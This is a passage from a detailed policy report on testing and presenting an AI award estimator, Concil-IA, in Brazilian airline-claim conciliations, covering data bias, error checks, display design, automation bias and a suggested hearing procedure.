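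The team could train one model with the copies and one without, then test both on the untouched judgments. The copies may improve estimates for very serious cases but worsen them for ordinary ones. Ordinary claims are more common, but a passenger with a serious claim may lose more from a bad estimate, so the court should see the results for both kinds of claim.

### Claims that never reached a judge

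Settled claims are missing from the training data, but the court will also use the model for claims like them. Suppose 100 passengers suffered the same delay. The judge would award R$5,000 to 60 of them and R$9,000 to the other 40, who missed something important. The airline settles ten of the R$5,000 claims and 30 of the R$9,000 claims. The remaining 60 judgments average about R$5,670, while the average for all 100 claims would have been R$6,600.

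If the questionnaire records what the passengers missed, the model can still estimate both kinds of claim correctly, as long as some judgments of each kind remain. The error arises when the airline or the passenger knows something important that the questionnaire leaves out. If passengers with unusually strong evidence refuse to settle, the error is reversed, and the judgments will overstate what the other claims are worth.

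An ordinary test can't detect whether settlements have removed strong claims from the data, because the test cases also come from judgments. A court could ask judges what they would have awarded in a sample of settled claims, without showing them the settlement or the model's estimate. It could also look at airlines that never make an offer. Claims against them reach a judge whether they are strong or weak, unless the passenger gives up. If the model underestimates awards against these airlines but not against the others, settlements may have removed many strong claims from the data. This is only a clue, because the airlines may also differ in how they treat passengers.

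The problem is likely to be worse where more claims settle, as in Mato Grosso do Sul. It could also grow if the tool succeeds in increasing settlements, because fewer judgments would be left for training the next version.

### One court's habits

The judgments that Dal Pont and colleagues studied came from 31 judges, including volunteers whose drafts the chief judge could change. The data included the judge's name, which is not on the Concil-IA specialist's list of factors. If one judge would award R$4,000 and another R$7,000 on the same facts, the best single estimate is R$5,500, which is wrong by R$1,500 in both cases.

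No model can remove this part of the error without knowing who will decide. The team can estimate its size by finding judgments with identical recorded facts and measuring the average distance of their awards from the median. If that average is R$1,500, Concil-IA is already close to the best result possible with those facts. If it is R$600, a better model could reduce the error considerably.

A different court would have to test the tool on its own judgments. Even within a single court, estimates are less accurate for cases unlike the earlier judgments. In the test by Pu and colleagues, the best model had a mean absolute error of €8,143 on cases that resembled the earlier judgments and €10,797 on the rest.

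### Errors for different groups of passengers

The MAE may be acceptable even though the tool regularly underestimates awards for some passengers. Two groups can both have an MAE of R$1,500 when the estimates for one are too high as often as too low and the estimates for the other are always too low. A court should therefore calculate both the MAE and the signed average error for each group.

Concil-IA combines every kind of vulnerability, from old age to pregnancy, into a single factor, so someone would have to go back to the judgments to find out whether the estimates are worse for disabled passengers. The court should also compare how accurate the estimates are for passengers with and without lawyers, since those without one may rely most on the estimate.

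Small groups make firm conclusions difficult. A fifth of the 1,861 judgments is about 370, and if 5% of those passengers were pregnant, the test would include only 19. With errors as varied as Concil-IA's, chance could move the group's average error by about R$1,000 in either direction. If the team repeated the test five times, with a different fifth of the judgments each time, it would cover about 93 pregnant passengers and reduce that margin to about R$460.

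The court should also check the estimate's accuracy separately for large and small awards. In the European test, awards above €50,000 made up only 4% of cases, but the best model's estimates for them were off by about €126,000 on average. These cases accounted for roughly half of the model's overall mean absolute error.

Accurate estimates can still be unfair. If judges have awarded one group less for the same harm, a model that reproduces those awards will pass the test. Pu and colleagues warn that models trained on past compensation may repeat earlier decisions about whose suffering deserves recognition. To detect this, the court has to compare the groups' awards as well as the model's errors.

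### Ranges that contain the award a known share of the time

A range can tell the parties more than a single sum, but only if they know how often such ranges contain the actual award. The team can work this out from judgments it kept out of training. With 199 of them, it ranks the estimate's errors by size, ignoring direction, and takes the 160th smallest. If that error is R$2,800, an estimate of R$6,000 becomes a range from R$3,200 to R$8,800.

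Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. As long as new cases resemble the ones set aside, the ranges will contain the award at least 80% of the time on average. Concil-IA's published errors suggest that its 80% ranges would need to extend about R$2,700 to R$2,900 on either side of the estimate, or further if the copied cases made those errors look too small.

The 80% applies to all cases together, so the ranges might contain 90% of ordinary awards but only half of the serious ones. With a decision tree, the team can vary the width of the ranges, because each estimate comes from a group of similar judgments. If a group contains 30 awards, the team could leave out the three lowest and the three highest and show the range of the other 24. It would still have to check how often these ranges contain the award in new cases.

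The lowest and highest past awards aren't a good substitute. *A Bayesian Application in Judicial Decisions* (Zabala, 2019) describes a planned tool for judges in Rio Grande do Sul that places a case between them. The judge can choose a position from 0, the minimum, to 10, the maximum. In the 2023 UFSC data, the midpoint would be about R$12,650, twice the average award. Zabala also allows the tool to use historical averages and other statistics, which could correct this, but he reports no test results.

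### Language models as estimators

A court might want to skip the training and ask a large language model for an estimate. Pu and colleagues tested this on awards for non-financial harm at the European Court of Human Rights. Like moral damages in Brazil, these awards don't follow a fixed formula. They collected 14,575 judgments and removed the applicants' compensation claims and the court's reasoning about the award. The final test used 2,897 cases.

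| Method | MAE |
|---|---|
| Model built from many small decision trees | €9,881 |
| Best language model, with step-by-step instructions | €10,782 |
| Always predicting the training median | €11,006 |
| Always predicting zero | €11,713 |
| GPT-5.4, with step-by-step instructions | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4, without them | €25,438 |

The best model was only 10.2% more accurate than the overall median award, and it wasn't significantly better than taking the median award from similar earlier cases. The best language model, which came from a small, freely available family, barely improved on the overall median. Showing language models similar cases with their awards helped some and made others worse.

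The language models' answers could cover the right legal considerations and still contain absurd sums. In a case with 90 applicants, one predicted €450,000, as if each would receive €5,000, but the court had awarded €12,500 in total. A court that tries a language model on airline claims should check how it handles families who sue together.

When the researchers also gave two systems the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning, the systems' errors fell by about half. Any test in which a model can read the judgment, including the one behind the older UFSC model's low error, may therefore understate how much the model would err without it.

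These results don't prove that language models would fail with airline claims. Human rights awards vary much more, about a third of the test cases ended with no award, and the researchers ran most of the language models only once in each setting. Newer models may also do better. But before relying on a model's convincing explanation, a court would need to see the model beat a simple baseline on the court's own cases. Pu and colleagues also say their benchmark isn't intended for legal advice or "settlement anchoring", and a court that showed such a prediction during negotiations would be doing something close to anchoring.

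### A short acceptance test

The court should set its conditions before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can relax them to suit the tool. Someone who didn't build the model should run the final test. Concil-IA estimates what the award would be if the airline is liable, so this test should use successful claims, and a separate test should cover the chance of winning. The limits below are suggestions for claims of this size, not legal standards.

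| Check | Condition for showing the estimate |
|---|---|
| Separate cases | No judgment or flight appears in more than one part, and the final part contains the latest judgments, including unusual ones |
| Simple guesses | The MAE is lower than that of the overall median and the median for each length of delay, by more than chance would explain |
| Direction | The average estimate is within R$300 of the average award |
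| Use in bargaining | At least two-thirds of the errors are below R$1,571, or the equivalent for the court's usual costs and chances |
| Groups | The tool doesn't underestimate any group by more than R$500 on average, and the court reports which groups are too small to judge |
| Range | The 80% ranges contain between 75% and 85% of awards, with separate results for low and high estimates |
| Settled claims | Judges' valuations of a sample of settled claims are not consistently above or below the estimates |

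If the model is no more accurate than a table of medians for each length of delay, the court can show the parties the table instead. If the model fails only for certain claims, such as those involving long baggage losses, the court can withhold the estimate in those cases until more judgments are available. If only the ranges fail, the team can widen them and test them again on judgments it has not yet used.

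## Choosing what the parties and the conciliator see, and when

An accurate estimate can still mislead a passenger if she sees it at the wrong time or without its margin of error. The court has to decide who sees the estimate, when, in what form and with how much explanation. Concil-IA's screens determine some of these choices and leave others to the court.

### Concil-IA's screens

Concil-IA runs in a web browser on a computer, tablet or phone. Its home page describes the tool as experimental and has one button for starting a conciliation and another for the project's publications. The first button leads to the liability form and then to the detailed questions.

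The results page shows a single sum in reais and the SHAP chart. The team doesn't mention a margin of error when describing this page.

Conciliators, judges, lawyers and parties all use the same screens. Conciliators can save time in a hearing with the "skip step" option, but the team doesn't explain which steps the option skips. The model can't calculate anything without answers, so the option presumably either reuses earlier answers or treats blank ones as "no". Reusing answers would help if the conciliator had already checked them with both sides. Treating blanks as "no" could lower the estimate for a passenger whose suitcase disappeared, because nobody asked her about it. A court should therefore allow the shortcut only after someone has completed the liability form and both parties have confirmed the answers.

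Two of the eight people who tried the interface in 2025 had doubts about the questions on delays, cancellations and rescheduling, and those answers affect the estimate more than almost any others. A passenger who fills in the form alone may make more mistakes than the judge and clerks who tested it. The published error figures don't include such mistakes, because those figures are based on facts taken from judgments. The results page should list the passenger's answers next to the estimate so that she can correct them.

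### Who sees the estimate

If only the conciliator sees the estimate, the parties can make their first offers without being influenced by it. The conciliator can also compare the estimate with what the parties say before suggesting a sum. This would give conciliators the information that Sabo found they lacked at the UFSC court. But the estimate would still reach the parties through the conciliator's suggestion, and they couldn't question a figure they had never seen.

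The estimate would influence the conciliator too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, people's final estimates were about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's. They gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. If conciliators reacted the same way, one who valued a claim at R$8,000 and then saw an estimate of R$6,000 would suggest about R$7,000. That would be sensible if both figures were equally reliable, but not if the conciliator knew about a serious harm that the questionnaire missed.

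#### A private assessment for one party

The Resolution Simulator gives its result to only one party. The American Arbitration Association (2026), a large American provider of private dispute resolution, announced it in March. The association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, describes four steps. The party uploads its own case and the other side's arguments, then checks the software's summary of the issues. The software produces an analysis with references to the documents, followed by a simulated decision. The decision is not binding, and no human arbitrator takes part.

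The simulator uses the same reasoning as the AAA's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards in small construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained that system on more than 1,500 earlier awards and planned to have the simulator in use by June. The AAA's product page gives August as the launch date, for construction and commercial disputes that arbitrators can decide from documents alone.

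One party supplies all the arguments the simulator considers, and before a case begins, that party may have to guess what its opponent will argue. The AAA calls the simulator neutral because it considers both sides' arguments. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that the AI may reinforce the submitting party's story, and that a party with more resources could use a simulated decision to push its opponent into a poor settlement. It contrasts the simulator with SCC Express, a service of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute. There, both sides must agree to the procedure and can present their case, and a human expert gives a reasoned assessment within 21 days.

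In a small claims court, a private estimate would be easier to justify for the passenger than for the airline, which already knows the usual awards. If only the passenger saw the estimate, the airline would also find it harder to work out the lowest offer she would accept. But the estimate can't stay private while anyone can use Concil-IA on the web, because the airline's lawyer can enter the same facts and get the same figure. A court that helped only one side would also find it hard to appear neutral.

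#### The same screen for everyone

The best default is to show both parties and the conciliator the same estimate, along with the answers it is based on. If the passenger said that the airline gave her no help, the airline can reply that it offered a meal voucher. The conciliator can then run the estimate twice, once for each version. The difference shows the parties roughly how much money depends on that disagreement, which may be only a few hundred reais.

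#### Confidential offers in Smartsettle ONE

Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian negotiation tool, works from the parties' bids and doesn't predict judgments. Each party moves two flags along a scale of possible sums: a green one for its open offer, which the other side sees, and a yellow one for how far it is secretly willing to go. Algorithms learn how the parties bid and guide them towards a settlement without revealing the secret bids. They also reward the party that makes the bigger effort to settle.

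Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* reports on the use of Smartsettle ONE in an English court claim in 2019. A trainer claimed about £2,000 in unpaid fees from a client after a counselling course. Telephone mediation with a court official had failed, and the court had fixed a hearing date. The parties then tried Smartsettle ONE and settled in less than an hour. The account comes from Graham Ross, a mediator who had been working with the Smartsettle team and introduced the parties to the tool. A court can infer very little about how often the tool would work from a single success with two willing parties.

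Confidential offers can help with bluffing, which an estimate doesn't address. If the passenger would accept R$3,900 and the airline would pay R$5,000, software that has both limits can find a deal even while both sides pretend to be further apart. But this doesn't show her whether R$3,900 is a sensible limit. If she undervalues her claim and sets her limit at R$2,100, she may settle faster but for too little. A court that uses both methods should show the estimate before it asks for confidential offers.

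### When they see it

#### Before filing

An early estimate helps the passenger decide whether a claim is worth her time, or what to ask for if she writes to the airline first. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy's *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* cites research in which people viewed AI more favourably than human decision-makers at early stages of a legal process, but less favourably at later ones. People may therefore accept the tool more readily early on, although much of the research the paper reviews predates today's language models.

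The disadvantage is that nobody has yet checked her answers. If she believes an airline that wrongly blames the weather, Concil-IA's screening question may lead her to drop a good claim, and the court would never learn of it. A version for use at home should include a notice that the airline's explanation may be wrong and that she can still file.

#### Before the first offers

A passenger who has seen a reasonable estimate before the airline's opening offer can compare the two, so a low offer may be less likely to anchor the passenger's expectations.

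The court could ask both sides to write down their own valuation before they see the estimate. This would give them a chance to think about the case for themselves, but the estimate would still influence them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had already made a forecast moved 41% of the way towards the advice of a personal AI system and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. At that rate, a passenger who wrote down R$8,000 and then saw an AI estimate of R$6,000 would revise her figure to about R$7,200. However, claimants may respond differently from forecasters, who had no claim to defend. Most of the dismissed workers in Mexico City didn't lower their expectations at all.

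#### Only at deadlock

Waiting until the talks stall to show the estimate lets parties who can settle by themselves do so without the court's influence. By then, the conciliator has also heard more of the facts and can enter better answers. But a passenger who undervalues her claim may accept R$2,500 in the first ten minutes and never see the estimate that would have helped her most. And when the talks do stall, the parties may have only a few minutes left, and the pathology study suggests that they would then rely on the estimate more heavily.

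The court should therefore show the estimate shortly before the first offers, perhaps in a preparation session, and leave enough time to discuss it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared 20 people prepared by an AI system with 18 prepared by human mediators. Confidence in the outcome rose similarly in both groups, from 3.27 to 4.07 with the AI and from 3.18 to 3.91 with the human mediators. Only the human mediators significantly raised people's confidence in their ability to negotiate. The groups were small, people rated themselves straight afterwards, and the study didn't test outcome estimates, so it supports preparing people but not leaving a passenger to read an estimate on a screen without anyone to discuss it with.

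### What form the estimate takes

The same claim can look very different depending on the form:

| Form | What the passenger might see | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | R$6,000 | Quick to understand | Looks more exact than it is |
| Range | R$3,200 to R$8,800, which should contain about eight in ten awards | Shows the uncertainty | Each side may pick the end it prefers |
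| Similar past cases | Five judgments with awards from R$3,000 to R$9,000 | Lets her compare the facts | Takes time, and a few cases can mislead |
| Factors without a number | The long delay and lack of help favour her | Gives her no anchor | Leaves her without an idea of the sum |

Studies that directly test whether a range sways people less than a single AI estimate are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns confidence levels, which show how certain a model is about its answer. In the experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people's reliance on the AI improved significantly when they saw its confidence level, while written and visual explanations made little difference. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an older experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores also helped people judge how far to trust a model. Confidence levels differ from ranges of sums, but both show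 people when to be cautious.

Some people may ignore this information. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants less inclined to think hard ranked the AI's prediction as more important than its accuracy. The others showed no clear preference. If the court prints R$6,000 in large type and the margin of error in small type below, some passengers will notice only the R$6,000. The range should therefore come first and be at least as prominent as the single figure.

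Labelling the figure as AI-generated isn't enough either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of advice labelled as coming from AI but relied on it just as much as on identical advice without the label. The law requires the court to include such a label, but the court shouldn't expect it to protect the passenger from a bad estimate.

Past cases could be a useful addition to the range. Concil-IA's decision tree already places each claim in a group of similar judgments, so the court could show a few of them with the names removed. It should leave out the copies that the team made to balance the data, and select the cases by a fixed rule, such as always showing the lowest, middle and highest awards in the group, with the facts of each case. The parties might suspect bias if the conciliator chose the cases, and the airline's lawyer would probably choose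 ones that favor the airline.

Showing only the factors would suit a hearing where both sides know the usual awards but disagree about the strength of the case. It is also the closest option to the exercise in which students who listed the weaknesses in their own case settled more often. It is a poor choice for a passenger on her own, because the airline would still know the likely award and she wouldn't.

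### How much explanation to give

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an estimate, which is partly why the Concil-IA team added its chart. The court also needs the explanation to help people reject a wrong estimate, which is harder.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation. A second saw scores for how much each feature mattered, which is close to Concil-IA's chart. The other two groups saw counterfactuals, which describe how the facts would have to differ for the prediction to change. One saw a single alternative value for a feature and the other saw a range.

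Only the group shown ranges of values estimated prices significantly better than the group shown no explanations. This group also chose the AI's estimate over their own significantly more often when later given the choice. The feature scores had no significant effect on either result. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, though they call the ranges clearly superior. The experiment therefore supports ranges over no explanation more firmly than over feature scores.

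Relying more on the AI mostly helped in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. When the researchers hid three of the ten features from participants, all four groups chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. A hearing may involve the opposite problem, since the passenger can know something important that isn't in the model's input.

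Other research suggests that explanations may lead people to trust wrong estimates. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, cites a study in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the explanations they liked and trusted least. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people believe plausible written explanations without checking them closely, and proposes giving explanations when a user's trust is low. A passenger in a courthouse may already trust the estimate because it seems to come from the court, so a fluent explanation supporting it could do more harm than good.

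Asking the passenger a question that makes her check the estimate is more promising. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends asking users why the AI might be wrong. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions about diabetes. Neither source deals with settlement talks, but the court can easily adapt the idea by asking the passenger what happened that the form didn't cover.

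Concil-IA's chart is worth keeping as an optional second page, where the conciliator can use it to find wrong answers. The first page needs only two or three facts and a sentence about what would change the result, such as "With a delay of between four and eight hours, the estimate would be about R$5,000." The model already groups delays into bands, so the team could produce these sentences with little extra work.

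### Sample text for a consumer without a lawyer

The following text puts the range first and puts the request for missing facts before any discussion of money. Its figures come from the earlier examples, and a court would have to replace them with results from its own tests.

> If you win, a judge would probably award you between **R$3,200 and R$8,800**, with a middle estimate of R$6,000. A computer program, not the judge, calculated these sums from past judgments and the answers on your form. It assumes that the judge will accept those answers and find the airline responsible. If the judge does not, you may receive nothing. The middle estimate is wrong by about R$1,700 on average, and sometimes by much more. In about 2 out of 10 successful cases, the award falls outside the range. If you missed something important, such as a medical appointment or a family event, the program may not know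 about it, and you can tell the conciliator before you discuss money. **You can refuse any offer** without a fee or penalty. Your case will then continue, and you will need to come to the next hearing. If you accept an offer and the judge approves the agreement, your case will normally end. You will not be able to ask for more money later for the same problem.

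## How the conciliator uses the estimate and the judge checks the agreement

The sample notice invites the passenger to mention anything important that the program may have missed. This helps only if the conciliator draws out the missing fact, judges whether it matters and stops the parties from treating the figure as a ruling. After that, only the judge can stop a bad agreement from becoming enforceable, by refusing to approve it.

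### What the conciliator owes the parties

The conciliator's duties are in a code of ethics annexed to the CNJ's *Resolução nº 125, de 29 de novembro de 2010* (2010). The code is binding. A conciliator who breaks it loses their place on the court's register and may not conciliate for any other Brazilian court. Four of the duties bear directly on an outcome estimate:

| Duty | What the code requires | What follows for an estimate |
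|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | No favouritism, preference or prejudice | Both sides get the same figure and the same warnings, whoever benefits |
| Party autonomy | A voluntary decision, with freedom to break off at any time | Either side may disregard the figure |
| Informed decision | Full information about the parties' rights and the facts of their situation | The conciliator explains the margin of error and the option of going on to the judge |
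| No duty to produce a settlement | No forced agreement; at most, options that the parties may take or leave | The figure can support a suggestion but not an ultimatum |

The code also lets a conciliator refuse, suspend or interrupt a session when the conditions for holding it properly are missing. It requires conciliators to set aside their original profession, so a conciliator who is also a lawyer shouldn't back up the estimate with a legal opinion. If the parties need one, the conciliator can bring in a professional, provided everyone agrees.

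### Hearings without suggestions

Sabo found that conciliators at the UFSC court suggested no terms because they lacked organised information about likely judgments. The Portuguese version of her abstract is missing the word "not", which reverses the finding, but the stated reason makes sense only with the word restored.

*Audiência de conciliação e mediação inteligentes* (Sabo and Rover, 2021) describes six hearings held on 25 July 2018 at the conciliation centre in Maringá, Paraná, in cases from the ordinary civil courts, not small claims. Three failed because one or both parties did not attend. In the other three, the conciliator explained that a conciliator is not a judge and invited the parties to talk, but suggested no terms and mentioned no similar cases. One of these hearings ended in an agreement, and another ended without one because neither side had brought a proposal. In the third,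 the parties arranged to meet again because the defendant's offer depended on a bank loan.

Sabo and Rover blame the caseload, arguing that with a new hearing scheduled about every 20 minutes, conciliators have no time to read the files and work out options. Six hearings on one day can't establish that, and the observers don't report asking the conciliators for their reasons. A conciliator might also stay silent from caution, or because their training stressed listening. The explanation matters to a court considering buying or building an estimator. An estimate supplies some of the information conciliators may lack, but if they lack time, it gives them one more thing to explain in the same 20 minutes.

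### Whether a conciliator with a predicted award is still neutral

A conciliator can arguably show the parties an estimate and stay neutral. The airline's lawyer knows the usual awards and the passenger doesn't, so a conciliator who gives no figure leaves that advantage in place. The code expressly allows conciliators to create options and requires them to keep people informed about their rights. Showing both sides an estimate that is drawn from the court's own judgments, and that either side may reject, fulfils the duty to inform better than saying nothing.

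The opposing argument is that no figure is neutral. An estimate of R$6,000 helps the airline if the passenger was hoping for R$8,000, and helps the passenger if she would have taken R$2,500. The figure also carries the court's authority, so a person without a lawyer may find it hard to turn down an option backed by it. The conciliator who presents the figure usually can't say how reliable it is for that particular claim.

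An earlier wording of the CNJ's *Código de Ética de Conciliadores e Mediadores Judiciais* (2010) listed both neutrality and impartiality as principles. The current wording keeps impartiality but drops neutrality, which makes the first argument easier to defend. Impartiality concerns how the conciliator treats the parties, while strict neutrality would mean having no influence on the result, and any conciliator who suggests a sum already influences it.

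Impartiality rules out selective use of the estimate. A conciliator who shows it to a claimant asking for too much, but keeps quiet when another is about to accept R$2,500 for a claim worth R$4,200, obtains settlements at the claimants' expense. The court should therefore decide in advance when conciliators show the estimate, based only on its reliability and never on its likely effect on the bargaining.

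The conciliator's wording also matters. The conciliator can inform the passenger by saying, "The program's middle estimate is R$6,000 if you win, and it doesn't take your appointment into account." Saying "You won't get more than R$6,000 from the judge" is a threat, and the conciliator has no basis for that prediction.

### Automation bias and the conditions of a hearing

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or they follow a wrong recommendation even though they have better information. In a hearing, a conciliator might fail to ask about a missed appointment because the form has no box for it, or might hear about the appointment and still suggest R$6,000.

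In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only their instruments. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed research on software that advises doctors and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

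Time pressure and limited training could make the problem worse in court conciliation. In the study of AI advice, the pathologists relied more on the figure when they were short of time. The CNJ requires conciliators to complete at least 40 hours of theory and 60 hours of supervised practice. The syllabus includes "reality testing", in which the conciliator helps a party compare their hopes with what is likely to happen. Conciliators would probably use an estimate at that point, but the syllabus lists nothing on statistical predictions or AI.

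Since March 2026, courts have also had to adopt management plans for their conciliation centres, with targets and performance indicators, and the CNJ periodically revises the national conciliation targets. An approved settlement also counts towards the productivity figures of the centre and of the judge who signs it. In the foreword to the CNJ's anniversary book on the resolution, its president, Edson Fachin, writes that judicial efficiency depends on the quality of solutions as well as on the number of cases. The indicators will have to reflect quality as well, because a conciliator who questions a figure that both sides are about to accept risks losing a settlement that would count towards productivity.

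Fear of blame also encourages conciliators to follow the estimate. If a conciliator departs from it and the judge later awards something close to the estimate, the party who lost out can complain to the judge in charge of the centre. But when a conciliator follows a bad estimate and the case settles, nobody will learn what the judge would have awarded.

### Officials who use algorithmic advice

Research on conciliators who are given outcome estimates is lacking, so the closest evidence comes from other officials, of whom American judges are the best studied. Before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, many of these judges see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

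*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw the score. In the first 1,891 cases, seeing it made little overall difference to the decisions. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a much larger effect in Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

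An outcome estimate is a prediction, like the Wisconsin score, but a single sum in reais is also easy to read as a recommendation, like those in Kentucky. The Kentucky result suggests that the court should avoid labels such as "suggested settlement", which would give the conciliator the same kind of protection from blame.

Officials don't always defer to software more than to people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. People also follow bad advice from experts, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

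#### Green's critique of human oversight

Brazilian and European rules both rely on human oversight of tools like this one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that rely on human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the supervising these policies expect. Second, as a result, the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, and when something goes wrong the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch it.

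Green would keep a human involved but move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

People do sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records to go on.

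*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a different reply, that a person may be in the process for reasons other than correcting errors, such as treating people with dignity or giving them someone who has to answer for the result. A passenger may value a conciliator who listens to her even if that conciliator never improves on the estimate. This is a good reason to keep the conciliator, but it doesn't protect the passenger from a low figure, so a court can't use it to answer Green's first point.

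The Allegheny study suggests where oversight might work. A conciliator with the passenger in the room can learn facts that the model doesn't have, and may therefore notice when its estimate doesn't fit the case. But the conciliator has almost no chance of noticing that the model underestimates every award by R$700, because no single hearing would reveal it. The court has to find that kind of error in testing. In conciliation, unlike in most of Green's examples, the parties make the decision, so even a very sceptical conciliator can't stop a passenger from relying on a number she has seen.

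A court can produce the evidence Green asks for with a small, inexpensive test. It could give its conciliators 20 invented files, six of which contain a bad estimate caused by a mistyped delay or a fact missing from the form. Half the conciliators would follow a set procedure and the rest would work as they liked. If those with the procedure caught no more errors than the others, the court would know before launch that its main safeguard didn't work.

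### A procedure for the hearing

The following steps are a suggestion based on the code and the evidence on automation bias. Nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. Before opening the estimate, the conciliator reads the claim and writes down a rough sum or range, with a reason for it.
2. The conciliator goes through the form with both parties. If they disagree about an answer, the conciliator runs the estimate once for each version.
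3. The conciliator asks each side what happened that the form didn't cover, and tells them which of those facts the model can't take into account.
4. The conciliator decides whether to show the figure, on grounds that the court has set beforehand.
5. If the answer is yes, the conciliator gives the range first, repeats what is missing from it and reminds both sides that they are free to refuse any offer.
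6. After the hearing, the conciliator records whether they showed the figure and why.

The first step has some experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants also liked them less, so a court should expect some complaints and a few notes written after the estimate is on the screen.

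A new conciliator's first guess may be very unreliable. The conciliator should use it to see whether it differs from the AI estimate, and should not average the two. If the conciliator wrote down R$9,000 and the estimate is R$6,000, the conciliator should look for the reason, which may be a wrong answer on the form, a fact the form omits, or the conciliator's inexperience.

When people are encouraged to depart from a statistical estimate, they tend to do so too often and end up less accurate than the estimate. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed the problem in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) with the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A missed funeral is a similarly good reason to overrule the estimate, but a passenger seeming especially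 upset probably isn't, since many of the passengers in the past judgments were upset too.

This is why the fourth step needs fixed grounds. A conciliator could withhold the figure in these situations:

- An important fact is missing from the form and would probably change the award by more than the model's average error of R$1,672.
- The court has too few past judgments on this kind of claim.
- The parties can't agree on the answers, and the different versions give very different estimates.
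- One of the parties still doesn't understand the figure after an explanation.

If the airline's lawyer has already run the program, withholding the figure keeps it only from the passenger. The conciliator should ask both sides whether they have used it. If either has, it is fairer to show the figure to everyone and explain what is wrong with it.

These steps take time, so the first should come before the hearing, when the passenger can fill in the form. Checking the answers and asking about missing facts might still take ten minutes, which is half of a hearing slot like those in Maringá. If a court adds an estimate without lengthening its hearings, it creates the time pressure that makes people defer to the estimate.

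### A hearing with a missed funeral

In this invented case, a passenger arrives ten hours late, the airline gives her no meal or hotel room, and she misses her father's funeral. The program estimates R$6,000, with a range from R$3,200 to R$8,800. The judge would award her R$10,000 if she won. Her chance of winning is 70%, and continuing would cost her R$300 and the airline R$800, as before.

The form has no question about funerals, and probably only a handful of the judgments used to build the model involve anything similar. The decision tree would average any such judgment with those about ordinary long delays. The range doesn't help either, because it describes the spread of awards for all claims, and hers is far from typical.

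| | Using the estimate | Using the judge's likely award |
|---|---|---|
| Award if she wins | R$6,000 | R$10,000 |
| Passenger's minimum | R$3,900 | R$6,700 |
| Airline's maximum | R$5,000 | R$7,800 |

The airline offers R$4,800. According to the estimate, this is close to the most the airline would pay, and a conciliator who trusted the estimate might tell the claimant so. She would then settle for R$1,900 less than the minimum she should have accepted.

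Now suppose the conciliator follows the procedure. The clerk's summary of the claim mentions a "family commitment", so the conciliator writes "R$6,000 to R$8,000, ask about the commitment" in the note. When the two sides go through the form, they disagree about meal vouchers, but the estimates for their two versions differ by only R$400.

The conciliator then asks about the commitment, and she explains. The lawyer objects that she has filed no proof. Souza and Pontes observe in *Da oralidade à automação* that people who come without guidance often don't know what evidence to produce or which documents to attach. Their article offers no data on how often this happens, but the point is plausible, and it means an empty file doesn't show that a fact is untrue. The passenger finds the death notice and a message with the time of the service on her phone. The conciliator doesn't rule on this evidence,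 which is the judge's job, but both sides have now seen what the judge would see.

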